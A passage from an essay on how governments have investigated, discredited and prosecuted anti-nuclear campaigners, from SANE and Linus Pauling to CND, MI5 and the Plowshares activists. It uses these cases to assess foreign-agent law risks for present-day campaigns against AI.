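On 16 September, between Trump's posts, the Justice Department published a notice about unregistered foreign agents. The department reminded citizens and foreigners that they could face prosecution under FARA and Section 951. Wiley's lawyers quote its warning about governments that use "covert funding" to influence public debate illegally. The department acknowledged the First Amendment, but Klippenstein reports that the notice also mentioned "public demonstrations" and liability for activity that would "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power". An activist can further a foreign power's goals without any contact with it. FARA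 requires a relationship as well, but a reader who missed that condition could conclude that marching for an unpopular cause was a crime.

Klippenstein inferred from the notice's timing that it targeted opponents of AI, but it named no protests. The Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement read the same text as a threat to people protesting against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba (*The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government*, 2026). Both groups could feel threatened because the department's wording was vague. David Aaron and Adam Hickey, who discussed the announcement in a podcast for the legal site Just Security, considered it unusual (*What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, 2026).

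In early 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling espionage. But that September NSPM-7 directed investigators to pursue FARA charges against non-profits, Americans living abroad and Americans with close foreign ties whom they suspected of supporting domestic terrorism, as Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) explains. Most cases that became public in 2025 had begun under the previous administration. Prosecutors brought seven criminal FARA cases between 1966 and 2015, and several dozen after a critical inspector general's report in 2016, according to Covington's *A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026).

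No news report up to early December 2026 appears to describe a foreign-agent charge against an opponent of AI. The US Justice Department has announced such charges in other cases. In November a grand jury indicted a Russian, Igor D'iu, over an alleged scheme to watch a technology and defence company in Silicon Valley (*Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*, 2026). The department announced charges on 1 December against a Chinese citizen whom border officers had met at Detroit's airport (*Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent*, 2026). In its summaries, the department accused neither defendant of campaigning against AI.

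### When a campaign would have to register

A residents' association that opposes a data center does not have to register under FARA just because Chinese state television praises it or a socialist party brings people to a hearing, since nobody abroad has asked the association to do anything. The party's legal position would change if Singham asked it from Shanghai to campaign against data centers and it agreed. FARA treats an American abroad as a foreign principal unless his permanent home is still in the United States, so prosecutors might be able to bring a case without proving that the Chinese government knew about the request.

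A former mayor named Wang recently pleaded guilty under Section 951, admitting that some content on her website came from the Chinese government and that she posted it at the government's direction, Mondaq reports. The critical evidence of control was her own account of who decided what to publish.

The conviction of four black nationalist and allied activists is a more relevant warning for campaigners. Prosecutors said Aleksandr Ionov, a Russian working with his country's intelligence service, had funded and directed some of the activities of the African People's Socialist Party. The party had held its views on colonialism and reparations since the 1970s. In 2024 a jury acquitted its leaders of acting as unregistered Russian agents but convicted them of conspiring to do so, and they received probation and community service. An appeals court upheld the convictions on 5 August 2026, according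 to *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026) in The Militant, a socialist newspaper that opposes the prosecution. The defendants' sincere and long-held beliefs did not protect them, because the jury found they had agreed to act for a foreign government.

AI pause groups have foreign connections of a more ordinary kind. PauseAI began in Utrecht, and under FARA a Dutch association is a foreign principal just as a Chinese ministry is. An American group that lobbied Congress at the association's request might have to register, but a group that adopted the same slogan on its own would not. Pause AI US runs separately, which makes registration less likely only if it makes its own decisions. The Act exempts work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest, and the Justice Department is rewriting the Act's rules. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward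 with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), the department expects to widen the exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use. Campaign groups may benefit much less from these changes.

A global treaty also requires talking to China. Western and Chinese scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Campaigners who want Beijing to accept limits have good reason to join such meetings, but doing so will put them in contact with people whom an investigator could connect to the Chinese state. Publishing who attended, who paid and what each side proposed would make it harder to present a meeting as evidence of control. Dated drafts of a group's demands would also help show where the demands came from, as Forsberg's 1980 proposal did when critics tried to trace the Freeze to Brezhnev.

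## Public discrediting and professional punishment

An official who cannot prove that a foreign power controls a campaign can still lead the public to suspect it. Open rebuttal, in which ministers argue under their own names from evidence the other side can check, is legitimate because a government has as much right to argue as its critics do. In November 1981, for example, John Major, then a junior Conservative MP, asked the defence ministry to publish a factual pamphlet answering a CND brochure (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Written Question on Defence Policy*, 1981). Voters could have compared the two. Undignified tactics can also be part of ordinary politics. BBC News' *Margaret Thatcher aides used Prince William in media war* reports that the prime minister's staff used photographs of the baby prince to try to distract attention from an anti-nuclear march in 1983.

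Discrediting means attacking a critic's character or loyalty instead of the argument. Journalists do this as well as governments. When Time's *How Sane the SANE?* called the chemist Linus Pauling a longtime supporter of "Communist-line fronts", he could answer in print. But a government can also draw on secret files, compel people to testify, or take away a passport, a clearance or a grant. Once officials use any of these powers, the target can no longer reply on equal terms.

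### The two answers to Albert Schweitzer

American officials used both methods at once against Albert Schweitzer, the physician and Nobel Peace laureate who ran a hospital in Gabon. In April 1957 Radio Oslo broadcast his appeal for an end to nuclear testing. Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, published a polite reply. He called the risk from fallout "extremely small" and weighed it against the risk of abandoning a vital defence effort. Wittner found in *Blacklisting Schweitzer* that Libby's reply attracted far more attention in the United States than the appeal itself.

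Declassified papers show what officials did in private. CBS was considering a special programme on the appeal and asked whether the Commission would cooperate. The Commission's public relations director avoided answering, which Wittner concludes helped to kill the idea. The CIA gave the State Department copies of four of Schweitzer's private letters. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, had the FBI investigate the American charity that supported Schweitzer's hospital, and three FBI reports concluded that it was an ordinary charity. When Schweitzer broadcast again in 1958, the American ambassador in Norway tried to find out whether someone else had written his talks. She learned that he had sent them in his own old-fashioned German handwriting.

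Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought it unwise for officials to answer these later broadcasts and suggested that private scientists challenge them in articles. Scientists were entitled to do so, but readers who did not know that the State Department wanted the articles would have thought the scientists were acting independently.

Schweitzer kept speaking, and in a late 1958 Gallup poll Americans ranked him third among the men they most admired, up from fourth two years earlier. The secret inquiries did him little harm because investigators found nothing to use against him, and because he lived in Gabon and did not depend on an American employer. James Green, an American consul who visited him, reported that his humanitarian convictions "happen—unfortunately—to coincide" with Soviet policy. The State Department still advised President Eisenhower not to join Princeton University in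 inviting him to collect an honorary degree.

### Senator Dodd and SANE

Unlike the State Department, Congress could summon critics and question them under oath. On 19 May 1960 SANE, the main American test-ban group, filled Madison Square Garden in New York. The speakers included the union leader Walter Reuther and Alf Landon, a former Republican candidate for president. Glazer (1961), in *The Peace Movement in America*, wrote that SANE briefly looked as if it might become a powerful political force. Immediately after the rally, Senator Thomas Dodd, the acting chairman of the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, accused SANE of letting communists infiltrate it.

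SANE replied that it resented the intrusion and could uphold its principles without help from Congress. Its national committee then set out to remove communists and their sympathisers. More than 50 local groups in New York had belonged to a regional committee, and each now had to apply to the national office for a charter. The charter said that SANE would not welcome people "not free because of party discipline or political allegiance" to judge totalitarian states by the same standards as other countries. Glazer reported that about 25 groups had refused to apply or would refuse, and that some had formed a rival organisation. Pauling resigned as a sponsor, and Robert Gilmore of the American Friends Service Committee also left.

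There were good reasons for the rule. A campaign that wants both superpowers to stop testing needs members willing to criticise both. Glazer, a sociologist and peace campaigner, doubted that many disciplined Communist Party members had joined SANE. He worried more about people who had left the party or never belonged to it but still judged Moscow leniently. He thought they drove away anti-communists who wanted disarmament.

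The pacifist A. J. Muste also opposed alliances with communists, but he thought SANE could keep them out just by stating its position clearly and working for it. He was especially bitter that some of its leaders had met a member of Dodd's staff. Glazer thought SANE had been wise, but he conceded that it would lose more of the young people the movement most needed. SANE might have adopted the same rule with less trouble in a quieter year, but because it came straight after a senator's attack, many members saw it as a loyalty test.

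SANE's decision to end its New York charters in November 1960 also failed to satisfy the subcommittee. In March 1961 Senator James Eastland, the subcommittee's chairman, published charges of communist infiltration based on 24 witnesses heard in secret. The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland* reported that nine of them were chairmen of New York groups who had invoked the Fifth Amendment, the right not to incriminate oneself. Eastland was therefore attacking SANE for a problem that it had already tried to solve, at the cost of a split.

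Because the testimony was secret, the public could read Eastland's conclusions but could not check them. A refusal to answer does not prove membership, since an innocent witness might also fear prosecution, but many readers would have taken it as a confession. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, a sponsor of SANE, believed that the subcommittee wanted to discredit the whole disarmament movement. When a reporter asked whether Eastland had timed his charges to coincide with the test-ban talks in Geneva, Hughes said he would not be surprised, but this was only a suspicion.

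Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, blames part of the damage on the confused response of SANE's chairman, Norman Cousins, and on the group's later quarrel over Vietnam. Other committees held similar hearings, and the House Un-American Activities Committee questioned Women Strike for Peace in December 1962 (hearing record, *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement*).

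### Linus Pauling and the names

At a hearing on 21 June 1960, Dodd's subcommittee also asked Pauling who had helped him gather signatures for his 1958 petition against nuclear tests. Pauling refused to name them and did not invoke the Fifth Amendment. According to *Anti-Test Campaign*, a press report from that day, he said he would not protect himself "by sacrificing the idealistic young people" who had helped him. He believed the subcommittee would use the names for reprisals, whatever it promised.

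Pauling could have gone to jail for contempt of Congress, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Linus Carl Pauling* (1960) pointed out. In 1959 the Supreme Court had upheld, by five votes to four, the contempt conviction of Lloyd Barenblatt, a college teacher who had refused on free speech grounds to answer a House committee's questions about communism. Pauling sued to stop the subcommittee, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Pauling v. Eastland*, 1960).

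Dodd (1960) defended the inquiry in a letter to the press, *The Case of Dr. Pauling*. He wrote that he was investigating whether communists had organised the petition, not Pauling's opinions, and that most of the signatories had acted in good faith. Pauling had given the United Nations typed lists, so Dodd asked for the original signatures and the letters that accompanied them. He argued that a petition is a public act and confers no right to anonymity.

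This argument is fair for the signatures, because people who sign a petition want others to see their names, but it is weaker for the letters. A young researcher who collected colleagues' signatures and mailed them to Pauling had not addressed the public. Dodd also called the fear of reprisals "preposterous", given that many Americans shared Pauling's view of testing. But Pauling had already lost a passport, a security clearance and research grants. The subcommittee could not impose such penalties itself, but employers and government agencies could, and they could read its reports. The Harvard Crimson's *Men of Good Will* (1960) made the same point, arguing that Senate committees "do not operate in vacuums".

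Pauling testified again in October and still withheld the names, and the Senate never cited him for contempt. In March 1961 the subcommittee accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and claimed that communists had exploited his petition, according to The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961). Its staff also wrote a 139-page analysis of the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the staff stressed that some founders had supported communist causes. Pauling went on speaking, and the people who had collected signatures for him stayed anonymous.

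### DS19 and Michael Heseltine's speech

The main British dispute of this kind concerned Defence Secretariat 19 (DS19), a defence ministry unit that Michael Heseltine set up soon after he became defence secretary. A later minister said that it existed from February to September 1983, had eight staff and advised Heseltine on how to explain the government's policy on deterrence and disarmament (Hansard, 1986). By that account, DS19 was a unit for open rebuttal. The Special Branch Files Project says it began in March and worked closely with F branch, the part of MI5 that studied subversion.

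Cathy Massiter of MI5 said in an account published in the Guardian that a senior DS19 official had asked her boss about the subversive affiliations of CND's leading members, including its council and staff. Her superiors told her to extract unclassified information on the leaders' far-left connections from MI5's files. She wrote a report, and MI5 passed it to DS19.

Massiter objected that MI5 was supplying information on a party political issue, because Labour had adopted unilateral disarmament as policy and an election was close. Some colleagues agreed with her. MI5's only published rules, issued by the Home Secretary David Maxwell Fyfe in 1952, required the service to be "absolutely free from any political bias or influence". Officers had no way to take a failed objection further except to resign.

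On 23 April 1983 Heseltine said in a speech that CND was "led and dominated by left-wing activists", from Labour members to Communists. Cutcher reports that he also wrote to Conservative candidates in every marginal constituency with details of the CND leaders' politics. When Massiter's claims became public in 1985, some journalists concluded that the speech had drawn on her report.

Lewis (1985), in *Role of MI5*, a letter to *The Times*, denied that MI5 had supplied the material ministers used against CND. Julian Lewis directed the Coalition for Peace Through Security, a group run by three people who had stood as Conservative candidates in 1983. He wrote that the group had studied CND's leaders for nearly four years without help from MI5. He also wrote that "by far the greatest part" of what Heseltine and another minister used came from internal CND literature and his own confidential report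 on CND's 1982 conference, completed in January 1983. Lewis (1997), in *CND Challenged over MI5 Claims*, repeated the denial after CND's Bruce Kent again accused ministers of using MI5's information.

Lewis had a political interest in clearing the ministers, but his account is plausible. His report was ready before DS19 existed. Kent had acknowledged in an internal CND paper that the Coalition had published a complete political breakdown of the council elected in 1983. Lewis's sources included internal CND documents, but a private group can obtain such papers without using state powers.

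Massiter and Lewis could both be right. In the Guardian transcript, she said that MI5 sent a report to DS19, but not that Heseltine quoted it. Lewis could vouch for what he had supplied, but he could not know everything that MI5 had sent. The wording of the speech doesn't show which report Heseltine used, because a Communist on CND's council would appear in both MI5's report and Lewis's. Historians would need to compare Massiter's report with DS19's own papers.

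If Lewis was right, the speech was a harsh but open rebuttal. CND claimed to be non-partisan, and it was fair to tell voters that many of its leaders belonged to the Labour Party. But his answer does not address Massiter's complaint, because MI5 had no business preparing a report on one side of an election issue, even if Heseltine never opened it. The speech also did not silence its targets, since CND held the largest march in its history six months later.

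### Why experts are a special target

Heseltine could question the motives of CND's leaders, but he had no power over their jobs. Scientists who work on a technology are more vulnerable to professional punishment, and they can also do more to undermine official claims about it. In the fallout debate, the Atomic Energy Commission compared the danger with that of wearing a watch with a luminous radium dial, while Pauling's side warned of some 200,000 miscarriages and infant deaths over several generations. Tom Hager, Pauling's biographer, explains in *The Price of Controversy* that both sides used essentially the same data. The Commission calculated the added risk to one person in a lifetime, while Pauling added up the worst case for the whole world. Unlike an ordinary marcher, Pauling could show what the official comparison left out.

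Governments also keep much of the evidence on strategic technologies secret, so few people outside government may be able to check what officials say. Those few often depend on the state for access to information, research money or permission to travel, much as critics inside AI companies depend on their employers. Officials therefore have a stronger motive to punish these experts and more ways to do it.

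| Target | Who applied or threatened the penalty | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, 1954 | Atomic Energy Commission | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made access to secrets depend on a person's character, associations and loyalty |
| Linus Pauling and others, from 1952 | State Department | The discretion over passports that the department claimed under an act of 1926 |
| President's Science Advisory Committee, 1973 | President Nixon | A president's freedom to choose his own advisers |
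| Pentagon-funded critics of missile defence, 1985–86 | Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research | The Pentagon's discretion over grants |

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In October 1949 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on it anyway. In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, citing his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

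A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The Commission's lawyer could use secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance to read. The FBI had also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on reports of his conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed, four votes to one, on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract expired. The Commission could have let the contract lapse, so the main effect of the vote was a public verdict on his character.

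The best argument for revoking Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954 is that he had lied to security officers. In 1943 he gave them a false account of an attempt to get information from the atomic bomb project for the Soviet Union, to protect a friend. A clerk who did that would probably have lost access at once. But the Atomic Energy Commission already knew about the episode in 1947, when it let him keep his clearance. The most important change after that was his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The Commission's majority said it gave that advice no weight, although the charges against him had included it.

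Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and went on lecturing, but the penalty nearly silenced him on nuclear policy. He mostly stayed out of public argument about it, and in 1955 he declined to sign Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war. Pauling, by contrast, returned to politics in 1954, and Hager names the attacks on Oppenheimer as one of the causes, along with the hydrogen bomb test at Bikini that spring. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the Commission had followed an unfair process that broke its own rules.

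### Passports, grants and Pauling's silence

In early 1952 the State Department refused Pauling a passport to attend a scientific conference in London. After the refusal became public, it gave him and his wife "limited" passports, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Linus Pauling, Distinguished Scientist, Denied Passport For His Political Views*. Press cuttings listed by Oregon State University date the change to July and show that leading physicists were protesting visa restrictions by October. The department relented fully in 1954, when Pauling needed to collect the Nobel Prize for Chemistry in Stockholm. It also refused passports to the singer Paul Robeson and Du Bois, whom a court had already acquitted of acting as a foreign agent.

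In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *Kent v. Dulles*, a case brought by the artist Rockwell Kent, that Congress had never authorised the Secretary of State to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations. By then the State Department had been doing so for years.

Pauling also faced pressure from his employer. In 1950 Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), set up two committees to determine whether there were grounds to dismiss him. Some trustees wanted him gone, and donors appeared to be holding back money. The Public Health Service withdrew research grants, and the government revoked his clearance in about 1951. Pauling then left some of the groups that had attracted suspicion and stopped making political speeches until 1954. Hager is not sure why, since Pauling also wanted to return to science, but the timing suggests that the penalties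 contributed.

Pauling's passport trouble came during the years when he kept quiet, and the FBI went on investigating him. Hager writes that his silence did not seem to be doing any good, so by 1954 he was speaking out again. Critics have no reason to stay quiet if officials keep punishing them anyway. The money from his 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry also made him less dependent on others, and on the world tour that followed he found that people in India and Japan shared his fears about fallout. He later had to give up his position as head of Caltech's chemistry division, and he left Caltech after its president reacted coldly to his Nobel Peace Prize in 1963.

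Few of Pauling's younger colleagues had a Nobel Prize to protect them. Hager recalls that Pauling's coworkers had to answer for working with "that communist Linus Pauling", and that some old friends began to avoid him. The government did not have to order or pay for these reactions.

### Nixon's scientific advisers

DuBridge, who had to decide what to do about Pauling, became President Nixon's first science adviser in 1969. That spring Nixon blocked the appointment of Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, as director of the National Science Foundation because Long opposed the administration's planned anti-missile system. Scientists protested, and Nixon admitted he had been wrong.

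The President's Science Advisory Committee was harder for Nixon to control. Eisenhower brought it into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its members were leading scientists who mostly kept their university or company posts. Some current and former members criticised the anti-missile system before Congress, and in 1970 Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, testified against the supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted to build. After his re-election in 1972, Nixon accepted the members' resignations and did not replace them. In January 1973 he announced that he would also abolish the White House science office and give its work to the director of the National Science Foundation.

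The administration called this streamlining. Many scientists saw it as punishment for the testimony, and the sequence of events makes their view credible, though Nixon also wanted a smaller White House staff. He had a legitimate concern, because a president needs to discuss options in private, and that is harder when advisers then campaign against his decision in Congress. But he could have dismissed the individuals, or asked members to choose between advising and testifying. By abolishing the committee, he also lost the advice of members who had never spoken in public.

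The abolition removed a group of independent scientists from the White House, but it did not silence Garwin, who became one of the best-known critics of missile defence in the 1980s. Although Congress created a new White House science office in 1976, no body had the old committee's standing in March 1983, when President Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Such a committee might have advised him that the plan would not work, though he might well have ignored the advice.

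### Physicists and missile defence

Reagan's plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". Its managers recruited university scientists in the spring of 1985 and described the response as overwhelming. In May, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign to refuse the money. Signatories pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", Physics Today reported in July 1985. Several thousand scientists eventually signed. The physicist David Mermin said Congress would see every application as a scientific endorsement of the plan, whatever disclaimers a university attached.

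The scientists also challenged the technical claims. In May 1985 more than 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences signed an appeal for a ban on space weapons. A spokesman, the physicist Henry Kendall, said no shield could stop a determined enemy, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). In June the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the programme because he believed nobody could write software reliable enough to run the system.

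Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, responded by threatening the funding of outspoken critics who took Pentagon money. He did not threaten people simply for refusing SDI grants, though many scientists belonged to both groups. At his confirmation hearing in July 1985, Hicks said that he was not interested in funding people who were outspoken in rejecting the department's aims, even for basic research. In 1986 he told the journal *Science* that scientists were "free to keep their mouths shut" and that he was free not to give them money. Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies* (1986) reported that computer scientists who doubted the SDI software had particularly annoyed him.

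Hicks had a point about fairness, since nobody has a right to a defence grant and taxpayers fund the Pentagon to defend the country. But a specialist who warns that a weapon's software cannot work is giving the department advice it needs. The Supreme Court has held since 1972 that the government may not deny people a benefit to punish them for protected speech, so a formal policy would have been vulnerable in court. Hicks said there was "no edict", and he later wrote that the Pentagon applied no political tests and that he had only given a personal view.

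Even his personal view carried weight, because he oversaw so much research funding. The Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' May Harm Economy, Research Group Says* reported a private research group's finding that the Pentagon supervised more than half of federally sponsored research in mathematics and computer science and over 80 per cent in electrical engineering. Sidney Drell, president of the American Physical Society, called the idea of a political test for basic research chilling.

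The threat hurt Hicks more than it hurt the critics. Senator William Proxmire called for his resignation, and a White House official described him as "a loose cannon". Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger defended Hicks's right to a personal opinion. Hicks soon announced that he would leave, though probably not only because of the row, since he had also lost a fight over his responsibilities. Physics Today reported that by September the Pentagon had moved Leo Young, a research director whom academics trusted, into the SDI programme to repair relations with universities.

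The boycott raised a similar question about pressure from fellow scientists. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the signatories' doubts about SDI but warned against pressing colleagues to refuse the money. In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Siekevitz replied that the funding was the result of political pressure and that scientists were free to urge one another to resist it. Siekevitz is right that persuasion between colleagues is legitimate, but Ruina's warning matters most for a junior researcher whose professor has signed the boycott pledge and will later write them a reference.

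Physics Today reported no case in which the Pentagon cut off a critic's grant. Signing the pledge and speaking out were easiest for tenured professors with other sources of money, though Wright and Gronlund spoke out without tenure or established careers. Other young scientists may have kept quiet because they expected to need a Pentagon grant one day, but nobody knows how many did.

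## Which tactics provoked a reaction

Donald Hicks got into political trouble soon after he threatened outspoken scientists, but the MI5 officers who tapped John Cox's telephone faced no public anger until Cathy Massiter described the tap a year and a half later. Hicks and the officers all abused their positions, so abuse alone does not explain when the public reacts. It is also unclear what makes agencies react to campaigners.

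Officials usually say they respond to lawbreaking. If that is true, lawful groups should attract little attention, and the response to other groups should grow with the seriousness of the offence. Campaigners often say, as Madeleine Haigh did, that agencies respond to political effectiveness. In that case, attention should rise when a movement gains members or embarrasses ministers, or when an election approaches, whether or not anyone has broken the law. The history of opposition to nuclear weapons allows a rough test of both claims, because opponents used tactics ranging from marching to damaging property with hammers.

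### Lawful protest

CND's 1983 marches support the campaigners' explanation. The marchers were almost entirely law-abiding, yet officials became most interested in CND's leaders as an election approached. Women Strike for Peace also stayed within the law, and a congressional committee summoned its leaders 13 months after their first strike.

But neither explanation accounts for Special Branch's report on nine young people in Haringey, or for the CIA's continued reporting on Women Strike for Peace after an officer had called such groups "very quiet". Once an agency has a file and a source, it tends to keep reporting out of habit.

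### The Wethersfield trial

The Committee of 100 formed in late 1960, with the philosopher Bertrand Russell as president, to add civil disobedience to CND's mass appeal. The founders hoped that naming a hundred organisers would deter police from picking out a few for arrest (Carroll 2010, *Danger! Official Secret*). On 17 September 1961 some 12,000 people sat down in Trafalgar Square, and police arrested 1,314 of them, mostly on minor charges. A magistrate had jailed Russell, aged 89, a few days earlier, which probably made the crowd bigger.

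The Committee then chose a military target, RAF Wethersfield in Essex, where American squadrons stood on constant alert. It planned for a few trained volunteers to enter the base on 9 December and stop aircraft taking off for about six hours, while everyone else sat in the road outside. The organisers planned to tell the press in advance. Police searched the Committee's office and several homes, and MPs complained about the searches on 6 December (Hansard, 1961). Two days later police arrested six organisers, according to Past Tense's *Today in legal history six Committee of 100 activists go on trial* (2017). No demonstrator got inside the base.

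Prosecutors charged the six under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1911, which made it a crime to enter a military site for a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the State". The Attorney-General told the court that nobody accused them of spying. Their lawyers wanted to argue that the aircraft carried nuclear bombs and that grounding them would benefit the state, but Mr Justice Havers refused to hear evidence on that point. The jury convicted all six on 20 February 1962 but recommended leniency, and Havers sent them to prison for 12 or 18 months.

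The defendants lost their final appeal in July 1962, in the House of Lords' *Chandler and Others v. Director of Public Prosecutions*. Lord Reid held that the government alone decides how to deploy and arm its forces, and that people may campaign to change its policy but cannot challenge it in court. Lord Radcliffe treated the defendants' wish to end nuclear weapons as their motive and the obstruction of the airfield as their purpose, and only the purpose counted. The ruling has a sound basis, because juries would otherwise decide defence policy. But it also meant that a jury would treat a pacifist's sit-down at an airbase much like an enemy's sabotage.

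MPs objected more to the choice of charge than to the prosecution. Reginald Paget, a Labour lawyer, said that the Act existed to protect the country from foreign enemies and that the campaigners' conduct had been a public nuisance (Hansard, 1962). The Attorney-General replied that the plan was meant to be "akin to sabotage" (Hansard, 1962).

The penalties partly support the officials' explanation. The Trafalgar Square sit-down was larger and more visible than the Wethersfield plan, but the plan, which would have interfered with armed aircraft, brought much heavier penalties. Lawbreaking does less to explain why prosecutors picked six leaders when, as one MP said, thousands considered themselves equally guilty. Carroll also notes that arrests and sentences became harsher as the Committee's popularity peaked.

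### Spies for Peace

In February 1963, about eight members of the Committee who were tired of sit-downs found a bunker near Reading from which officials would have governed part of southern England after a nuclear attack. The boiler-house door was unlocked, according to Walter (1988), an insider's account. They returned a week later, picked the lock, and photographed or copied what they found. In April they posted 3,000 copies of a pamphlet that gave the bunker's location, its staff and its telephone numbers.

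The group knew that a court had jailed two Oxford students for three months in 1958 over a magazine article about the interception of Soviet radio, so they wore gloves, burned their notes and threw the typewriter into a river. Several hundred people left CND's Easter march to surround the bunker, against the wishes of CND's stewards.

Special Branch raided about twenty people on 17 April and found nothing significant. The Home Secretary told Parliament that London police had seized 16 copies of the pamphlet while several thousand were in circulation (Hansard, 1963). Nobody faced charges over the original pamphlet. Walter's simpler explanation, that the authorities had no evidence, is more likely than Carroll's suggestion that they may have wanted to avoid a long public trial.

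A police inquiry was to be expected because the group had broken in, but the inquiry's scale is hard to explain by the harm done. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called the breach serious but told MPs that the disclosure was "not seriously damaging to the national interest" (Hansard, 1963). The *Daily Mail* had described the bunker system in some detail in 1961. The *Daily Telegraph* printed much of the pamphlet's content on 19 April 1963 by quoting a broadcast from Prague, and four days later Macmillan praised the press for its loyalty. Ministers seem to have objected to the embarrassment and to who had revealed the bunkers at least as much as to the information.

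The hunt did the government little good. Walter cites a poll that month in which 37 per cent of Londoners blamed the government for the affair, 5 per cent blamed CND, 1 per cent blamed the Committee of 100 and half had no opinion. In September an official report published details of the bunker system. The Committee revived for a few months, but its London branch was paralysed again by the end of August.

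Arrests had just caused a political crisis in West Germany. In October 1962 the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on Fallex 62, the NATO exercise whose results also appeared in the Spies for Peace pamphlet. Police occupied the magazine's offices, and its publisher spent more than three months in custody but was never tried. Students protested, ministers resigned from the coalition, and the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, lost his post.

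### Protest at the missile bases

In the 1980s protesters concentrated on three American bases in England: Greenham Common and Molesworth, which were due to receive cruise missiles, and Upper Heyford, which housed bombers. Women set up a camp at Greenham in September 1981. On New Year's Day 1983, 44 of them climbed the fence and danced on a half-built missile silo, and magistrates jailed 36 for two weeks when they refused to promise to keep the peace. In November 1983 Michael Heseltine, the Defence Secretary, told the Commons that guards might shoot intruders who got close to the missiles. Many women were prosecuted for breaking the base's by-laws, until the Law Lords ruled in 1990 that the by-laws were invalid because they took away local people's rights over the common.

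Heseltine also sent Margaret Thatcher a minute about security plans for demonstrations at Upper Heyford. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue entry for the minute, *Defence* (2016), lists general elections among its subjects. Protesters blockaded the base in the week before the June 1983 election, and police arrested about 750 of them for obstruction. Ministers probably had the election in mind as well.

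The clearest evidence comes from Molesworth, where a large force of soldiers and police cleared a peace camp overnight in early February 1985. Cordon (2016), in *National Archives*, describes a letter that month from J. L. Jones, a senior MI5 officer, to Downing Street about the two camps at the base. Downing Street had asked about them because the local MP, John Major, had warned that CND was trying to buy a property nearby, but MI5 knew of no such plan. Jones wrote that the camps consisted of "floating groups of Quakers and peace and ecology campaigners" and that neither depended on any subversive group. He also named a former Trotskyist on a CND committee who wanted more protest at the site. The camp's trespass explains why soldiers cleared it, but MI5 was answering a political query, and most of the activity Jones reported was lawful.

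### Hammers and boats

The Plowshares activists did more physical damage than any of these protesters. In September 1980 eight Catholic activists, including the priests Daniel and Philip Berrigan, entered a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. They hammered on nose cones for nuclear warheads and poured blood on documents. A state court sentenced them to up to ten years in prison, but in 1990, after long appeals, a judge reduced the sentences to time served. In 1984 four others damaged a missile silo in Missouri with a jackhammer, and two of them received 18-year sentences.

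The movement was tiny and never came close to changing policy, so effectiveness cannot explain those sentences, which are the best evidence that authorities respond to lawbreaking. American courts have also had to decide when such protest amounts to sabotage. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun, Megan Rice, and two men cut through the fences of a uranium storage site in Tennessee and painted slogans on the building. A jury convicted them of sabotage, but in 2015 an appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions because prosecutors had not proved an intent to interfere with national defence. The Law Lords were much stricter with the Wethersfield defendants in 1962, but those defendants, unlike Rice, had openly planned to ground aircraft.

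Protest voyages are harder to classify because a government can make a lawful voyage illegal. In 1958 four American pacifists sailed the *Golden Rule* from California towards the Pacific test site at Eniwetok. While they were at sea, the Atomic Energy Commission issued a regulation that closed the area to American citizens. A court in Honolulu jailed them for 60 days.

France used force against protest boats. HeinOnline's *The Sinking of the Rainbow Warrior* (2026) describes French commandos boarding boats near the country's Pacific test site and a naval vessel deliberately ramming a Greenpeace boat. In 1973 commandos beat the Greenpeace skipper David McTaggart. The navy denied the beating, but a crew member had hidden a roll of film that showed it.

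The two explanations seem to apply to different officials. Police and courts mostly responded to lawbreaking, and punished protesters most severely when they reached or threatened the weapons themselves. Intelligence officers, ministers and congressional committees took more interest in movements that might win votes, including lawful ones. Campaigners who obeyed the law generally stayed out of prison, but agencies still kept files on them.

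### When repression backfires

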